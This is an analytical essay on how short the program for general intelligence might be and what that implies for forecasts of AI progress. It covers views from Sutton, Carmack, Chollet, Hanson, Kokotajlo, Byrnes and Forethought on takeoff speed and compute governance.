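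The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of vision programs, which once relied on hand-designed descriptions of image features. Convolutional networks replaced these with little more than the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture, and methods with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

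Both ideas make a short program more plausible, since in each case more computation let people remove knowledge from the code. But they concern large amounts of computation that people can buy, and learners that also receive more and more data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, if the number of weights grows without limit while the data stay at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.85. The rest of the gap to 1.69 closes only with more data. This limit applies to transformers trained in the usual way. A predictor closer to Solomonoff induction would presumably learn more from the same text, but the improvement would come from a different algorithm rather than a larger network.

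A perfect predictor of human writing wouldn't necessarily act intelligently. If people often gave a wrong answer to a question, it would assign that answer a high probability. To choose good actions, it would need something like AIXI's planning or the rewards used in reinforcement learning. AIXI's definition suggests that the extra code may be short, but something must still supply the rewards.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of pure scaling, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, checkers and the software that manages a model's work. These tools are part of the system, so their code counts toward the program's length. However, an interpreter can be very short if it doesn't have to be fast, and a model that can write programs could write many of its own tools.

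Doubts about scaling have sometimes rested on temporary pauses. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports from late 2024 that the leading laboratories were disappointed with their largest training runs. OpenAI's loss barely improved for some time afterwards, then fell sharply in 2026. Reasoning models kept capabilities rising during the pause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three of four measures, these models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as others. A believer in scaling can count reasoning models as another use of computation, but they also required a new training method.

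People also disagree about how general the resulting systems are. Marcus points out that METR's best-known graph, which measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, requires success only half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models manage much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on such tests imply. These gaps count against calling current systems fully general by the human standard, but they leave open whether closing them would take more code, more experience or only more computation.

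## What short programs would imply for AI forecasts

Code, experience and computation become available at different speeds. Somebody can have a new idea overnight, but chip factories take years to build, and an agent can gather only so much experience in a month. Forecasts of AI therefore depend partly on which of the three limits progress. If only a short piece of code is missing, human-level AI might arrive suddenly and from an unexpected place.

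### Six forecasts from 2010

Salamon and colleagues developed this idea in their paper on how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had expected something like a compact physical theory. He said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead saw human intelligence as a Swiss army knife, a set of special-purpose tools suited to a particular environment.

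The closer McCarthy is to the truth, the more one should expect the six developments in this table, according to the paper.

| Forecast | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI comes from a conceptual breakthrough, not from more hardware or an accumulation of tricks | Mostly wrong. A few ideas mattered a great deal, but so did enormous growth in hardware and data |
| It comes without much warning | Mostly wrong. Public systems improved visibly for years, though particular abilities were hard to predict |
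| If neuroscience leads the way, brain-inspired AI comes before the emulation of a whole human brain | Untested. Neuroscience didn't lead the way |
| Superhuman AIs have a large advantage over people in designing AI algorithms | Early signs. Language models now propose improvements to training methods |
| Progress is sudden once AI passes the human level | True of chess, undecided for general intelligence |
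| People can understand intelligence well enough to build transparent, demonstrably safe AIs | Not so far |

According to the paper, if intelligence is more like a Swiss army knife, we should expect gradual progress, black-box technology, heuristics copied from the brain, and systems too complicated to prove things about or control in advance. People still disagree about whether any current system has reached human level, so the verdicts in the table are provisional. But AI in 2026 fits this second list much better, except for the copying of brain heuristics. The core of a language model's training code nevertheless fits in 200 lines, so short code is evidently not enough to make the six forecasts come true.

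A short program can still be hard to find. Blind search is infeasible for programs longer than a few hundred bits, so researchers need hints, and in machine learning many of the hints came from experiments that only became practical as computers improved. The first forecast treats a breakthrough and better hardware as alternatives, but the breakthrough may depend on better hardware.

A short program can also be slow, as *microgpt* would be at frontier scale. Language models improved as people bought more chips, which gave the world years of warning.

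The sixth forecast fails for a different reason. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can probably understand intelligence in principle, partly because much the same genes built the brains of people who chipped handaxes and people who designed nuclear reactors. But it notes that knowing a language model's architecture reveals almost nothing about what its weights do, since the same behaviour may come from machinery in a thousand different places. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, wrote every part of their program and could inspect all of it.

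The fourth and fifth forecasts also require that the first human-level design leave a lot of room for improvement. A design based on a compact theory might leave less. If people had already found a nearly optimal learning method, even a superhuman designer couldn't improve it much, though it could still run the method faster or on more hardware.

Salamon and colleagues concluded that their evidence "weakly" suggests intelligible designs and a relatively abrupt takeoff, and they called that evidence extremely preliminary. It included brain size, the separate evolution of complex learning in several animal lines, and the fact that universal learning algorithms "fit easily in 100 lines of Python". It also included AI's mixed record of general-purpose advances, such as Bayesian networks, and special-purpose tricks, such as Google's PageRank. They warned that the 100-line algorithms don't show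 whether anything equally general can run on realistic hardware.

### Public predictions of short code

Several well-known AI researchers and programmers expect the code for general intelligence to be short, but they mean very different lengths.

In a December 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, said that asymptotically optimal problem solvers, such as Hutter's, are "just a few lines of code". He said that the most successful recurrent neural networks, which process input one step at a time and keep a memory between steps, take "five lines of pseudocode". He concluded that "the final step will be a simple one". He accepted that those few lines rest on matrix multiplication, calculus and other abstractions developed over millennia. He also said that the universal methods are impractical, and suggested that a practical theory might need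 only "a few little tiny twists".

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, gave a larger figure in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, published on 2 February 2023. He said the source code for artificial general intelligence "is going to be a few tens of thousands of lines ..." and "something that one person could write". By comparison, he put the Chrome browser at 20 to 30 million lines. He thought the field was about half a dozen insights away, and gave a 60% chance of clear signs of success by 2030.

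Carmack argued mainly from the size of the human genome. He put human DNA at under a gigabyte and the part for the brain at about 40 megabytes, "not tightly coded". But 40 megabytes is 320 million bits, or between 1 and 9 million lines at the densities used earlier. His estimate of the program's length is therefore at least thirty times shorter than the upper limit he drew from biology. He must have based the shorter estimate on his belief that the genome is wasteful, or on his other argument, that the core code of systems like GPT-3 runs to only thousands of lines.

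François Chollet created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and the ARC tests, which measure how well people and machines handle unfamiliar puzzles. In a March 2026 interview, he suggested that general intelligence might turn out to be a codebase of under 10,000 lines working on a large knowledge base, according to a summary, Summify's *François Chollet*. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the kind of design he means. In this design, deep learning extracts reusable pieces of program from large amounts of data and stores them in a growing library. For each new problem, deep learning also suggests promising pieces, and a search assembles them into a program.

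| Prediction | Lines | Approximate bits | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, 2018 | A few, say 5 | 175 to 1,600 | Ready-made mathematical operations |
| Chollet, 2026 | Under 10,000 | Up to 350,000 to 3.2 million | The knowledge base |
| Carmack, 2023 | Tens of thousands, say 30,000 | 1 to 10 million | Supporting software, and whatever the system learns |

All three predictions are about programs that run on real computers, so they go well beyond the claim about enormous computing power.

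Chollet expected his third test, ARC-AGI-3, to be hard for methods that had done well on the second. It puts agents in small video games without instructions and measures how efficiently they learn to play. The best models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. A compact symbolic program may still exist and may need far less data, but large neural networks are improving quickly at the skill it was supposed to provide.

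### The case for many parts

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years, expects AI to improve through the accumulation of many separate innovations. He has argued that a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. He never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and he thinks most software innovations wait for hardware cheap enough to support them. He criticises the opposite scenario, in which a small team with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" finds one big innovation in software architecture that quickly leads to many more (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

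Later events support parts of both views. A comment in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores their old debate, credits Yudkowsky with expecting researchers to throw away so much earlier work. If intelligence were an accumulation of modules, we would expect researchers to keep the good ones. The comment credits Hanson on the role of human knowledge, because the most successful systems relied heavily on imitating people. It also says these systems mostly didn't create new knowledge, but that is out of date now that models prove long-standing conjectures.

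Both sides may also be right, Cosmides and Tooby about the finished mind and McCarthy about the learning method. One short training program now produces a model that writes software, translates and solves mathematical problems, though nobody wrote a module for each task. But the model's weights may well contain thousands of special-purpose mechanisms formed during training. In that case, the important questions for a forecast are how long the learning takes and what it needs to learn from.

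### A trillion times more computation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asks what people could build with the algorithms and ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The thought experiment separates computation from new ideas. His suggestions include much larger language models and game-playing agents, simulated evolution, and simulated brains. He then asks how likely it is that one of them would be transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He considers the answer the most important point of disagreement behind forecasts of when such AI will arrive.

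In terms of k(x, y), the experiment multiplies y by 10^12 without adding any new ideas to the program. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations. A trillion times that is about 3 × 10^35, which is well within physical limits.

| Short program | With 3 × 10^35 operations |
|---|---|
| Try every program for 10^9 steps | Reaches programs of about 88 bits, up from 48 |
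| Play perfect chess, at one operation per position | Covers one legal position in 1.6 billion |
| Repeat evolution, by Cotra's estimate for animal brains alone | Falls short by a factor of about 300,000 |
| Run a learner as efficient as the brain | Completes 300 billion human lifetimes of 30 years |
| Enlarge GPT-3 without adding text | Reduces the loss from 2.00 to 1.94, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula |

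Programs that only search gain almost nothing. Simulating evolution becomes feasible if a designer can make it a million times more efficient, near the low end of the gains Shulman and Bostrom considered, but the simulated world would require additional computation. The brain-like learner would have far more computation than it needs, but in 2020 nobody knew how to write one.

For language models, data is the tighter limit. Dividing the extra computation evenly between weights and text would require 3 × 10^17 tokens, about 20,000 times as many as Kimi K2 trained on. The thought experiment therefore depends heavily on whether methods that generate their own experience, such as self-play and simulation, can substitute for more text.

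A forecaster can turn an answer to Kokotajlo's question into a rough timeline. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a trillion times more computation would be enough, and spreads that chance evenly over the twelve factors of ten. Each factor of ten then adds almost 7 percentage points, and the first six together add 40.

The world may have covered about half the distance already. A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 300 times as much computation as GPT-3's. If better methods have also halved the computation needed every six to eight months, six years of progress multiply that by another 500 to 4,000, for a total of about 150,000 to 1.3 million times GPT-3. This is only a rough equivalent of Kokotajlo's experiment, because the methods that train models to reason at length didn't exist in 2020, and extra computation might not have made up for their absence.

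### A new algorithm on spare hardware

Suppose an efficient learning algorithm is short, but nobody has found it yet. Meanwhile, companies keep building data centres for less efficient methods. When someone finds the algorithm, they can immediately run it on far more hardware than it needs.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human cortex has and language models lack. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Nobody knows how that algorithm works, so he takes the cortex as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

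Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. If those models took about 10^24 operations, the new system would need 10^21. A gaming graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second would finish in about four months, and ten cards in under two weeks. A data centre that can perform 10^26 operations could train 100,000 such systems. Byrnes is therefore claiming that k(x, y) is fairly small even when y is only about 10^21, a far stronger claim than anything AIXItl supports.

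He also expects very little further work between the first impressive results and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, spread over at most about two years. His analogy is AlphaZero, which starts from nothing. Getting such a system to play as well as a skilled human takes a lot of work, but it then needs little more than extra training to become far better than any human. A language model, by contrast, gets much of its ability from imitating people, which helps it reach human knowledge quickly but is poorly suited to going further.

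One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but mentions wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as simple ideas that people could have had much earlier. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis might have a simple proof, even though no one had proved it despite a million-dollar prize.

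The Riemann example now counts against Byrnes's view, since mathematicians' long wait for a proof ended in November 2026 with one found with AI. He expects language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, and not to discover the better learning algorithm themselves. That is harder to believe of models that can solve famous problems. If they do discover it, AI will already be very capable by then, so the jump in capability would be smaller than in his scenario.

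Another objection, from Paul Christiano, is that designers will use every easy source of improvement, including more speed, size or copies, before AI reaches the human level, so progress should be smoother. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires an obstacle that takes years to remove but still allows impressive results, and he can't see what it would be. Data and computation have been such obstacles for today's systems. They might not hold back a brain-like learner if it needed as little of both as Byrnes thinks, but no working program yet shows that it would need so little.

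### Better software on fixed hardware

AI could progress rapidly even without the discovery of a single hidden algorithm. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. Better software lets more of these systems run on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

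As a simplified example, suppose that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the amount of research the AIs can do each month, and that the first doubling takes six months.

- If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 4.2 months and the third about 3. Progress keeps speeding up.
- If each takes twice as much research, every doubling takes six months.
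- If each takes four times as much, the second takes a year and the third two years.

Past data suggest which case is realistic. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months. If each doubling had needed twice as much research as the one before, research effort would also have had to double every six months to keep up that pace. It grew more slowly, so progress would probably speed up.

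Limited hardware and long training times could still slow automated AI research. On fixed hardware, even millions of automated researchers can run only a limited number of experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks that more efficient software would gradually speed up both experiments and training, but this is less certain than the growth figures. The past gains also came while the hardware for experiments was expanding, which weakens the estimate. If many of those gains came from better data, as Epoch AI suggests, the estimate would be weaker still.

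Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate that the first year after full automation would bring progress equivalent to six orders of magnitude more computation. That is about 20 doublings, which would take ten years at one every six months. It is also half of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude.

The length of the program matters little for AI forecasts. Better software reaches the same performance in fewer steps, often by using more code, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Automated researchers could keep adding thousands of small improvements that no person would have the patience to write. A short algorithm might have less room to improve. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that close to half the families had gained almost no efficiency on large problems over several decades.

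### Small groups

Carmack's prediction that one person could write the code suggests that a small company might get there first. His own, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in 2022. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* reported that he had hired one engineer and his brother, as chief financial officer, and expected to add one or two more in 2023. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he was by then working on a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick, and described his focus as fundamental, unsolved problems. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, has a team of 15, according to Y Combinator's *Ndea*. Neither group has announced a general intelligence, but after only a few years of work by a few people, that is weak evidence that small groups can't find one.

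The length of the code is also becoming a poor guide to who could write it, because coding agents can now produce large programs for a single user. The cost of running the code matters much more, and it could differ greatly between two equally short programs. Willison's figures for *nanochat* come to about $3 per processor-hour. If each processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Byrnes's 10^21 operations would cost about $2,000, while a training run of 10^26 operations would cost over $200 million.

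This difference changes which policies could work. If human-level AI needs a giant data centre, governments can watch a handful of companies. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it as soon as the method became known. He expects monitoring large data centres to help only slightly. Forethought raises a milder version of this problem, because better software steadily reduces the computation needed for any dangerous ability, so fixed limits on computation go out of date.
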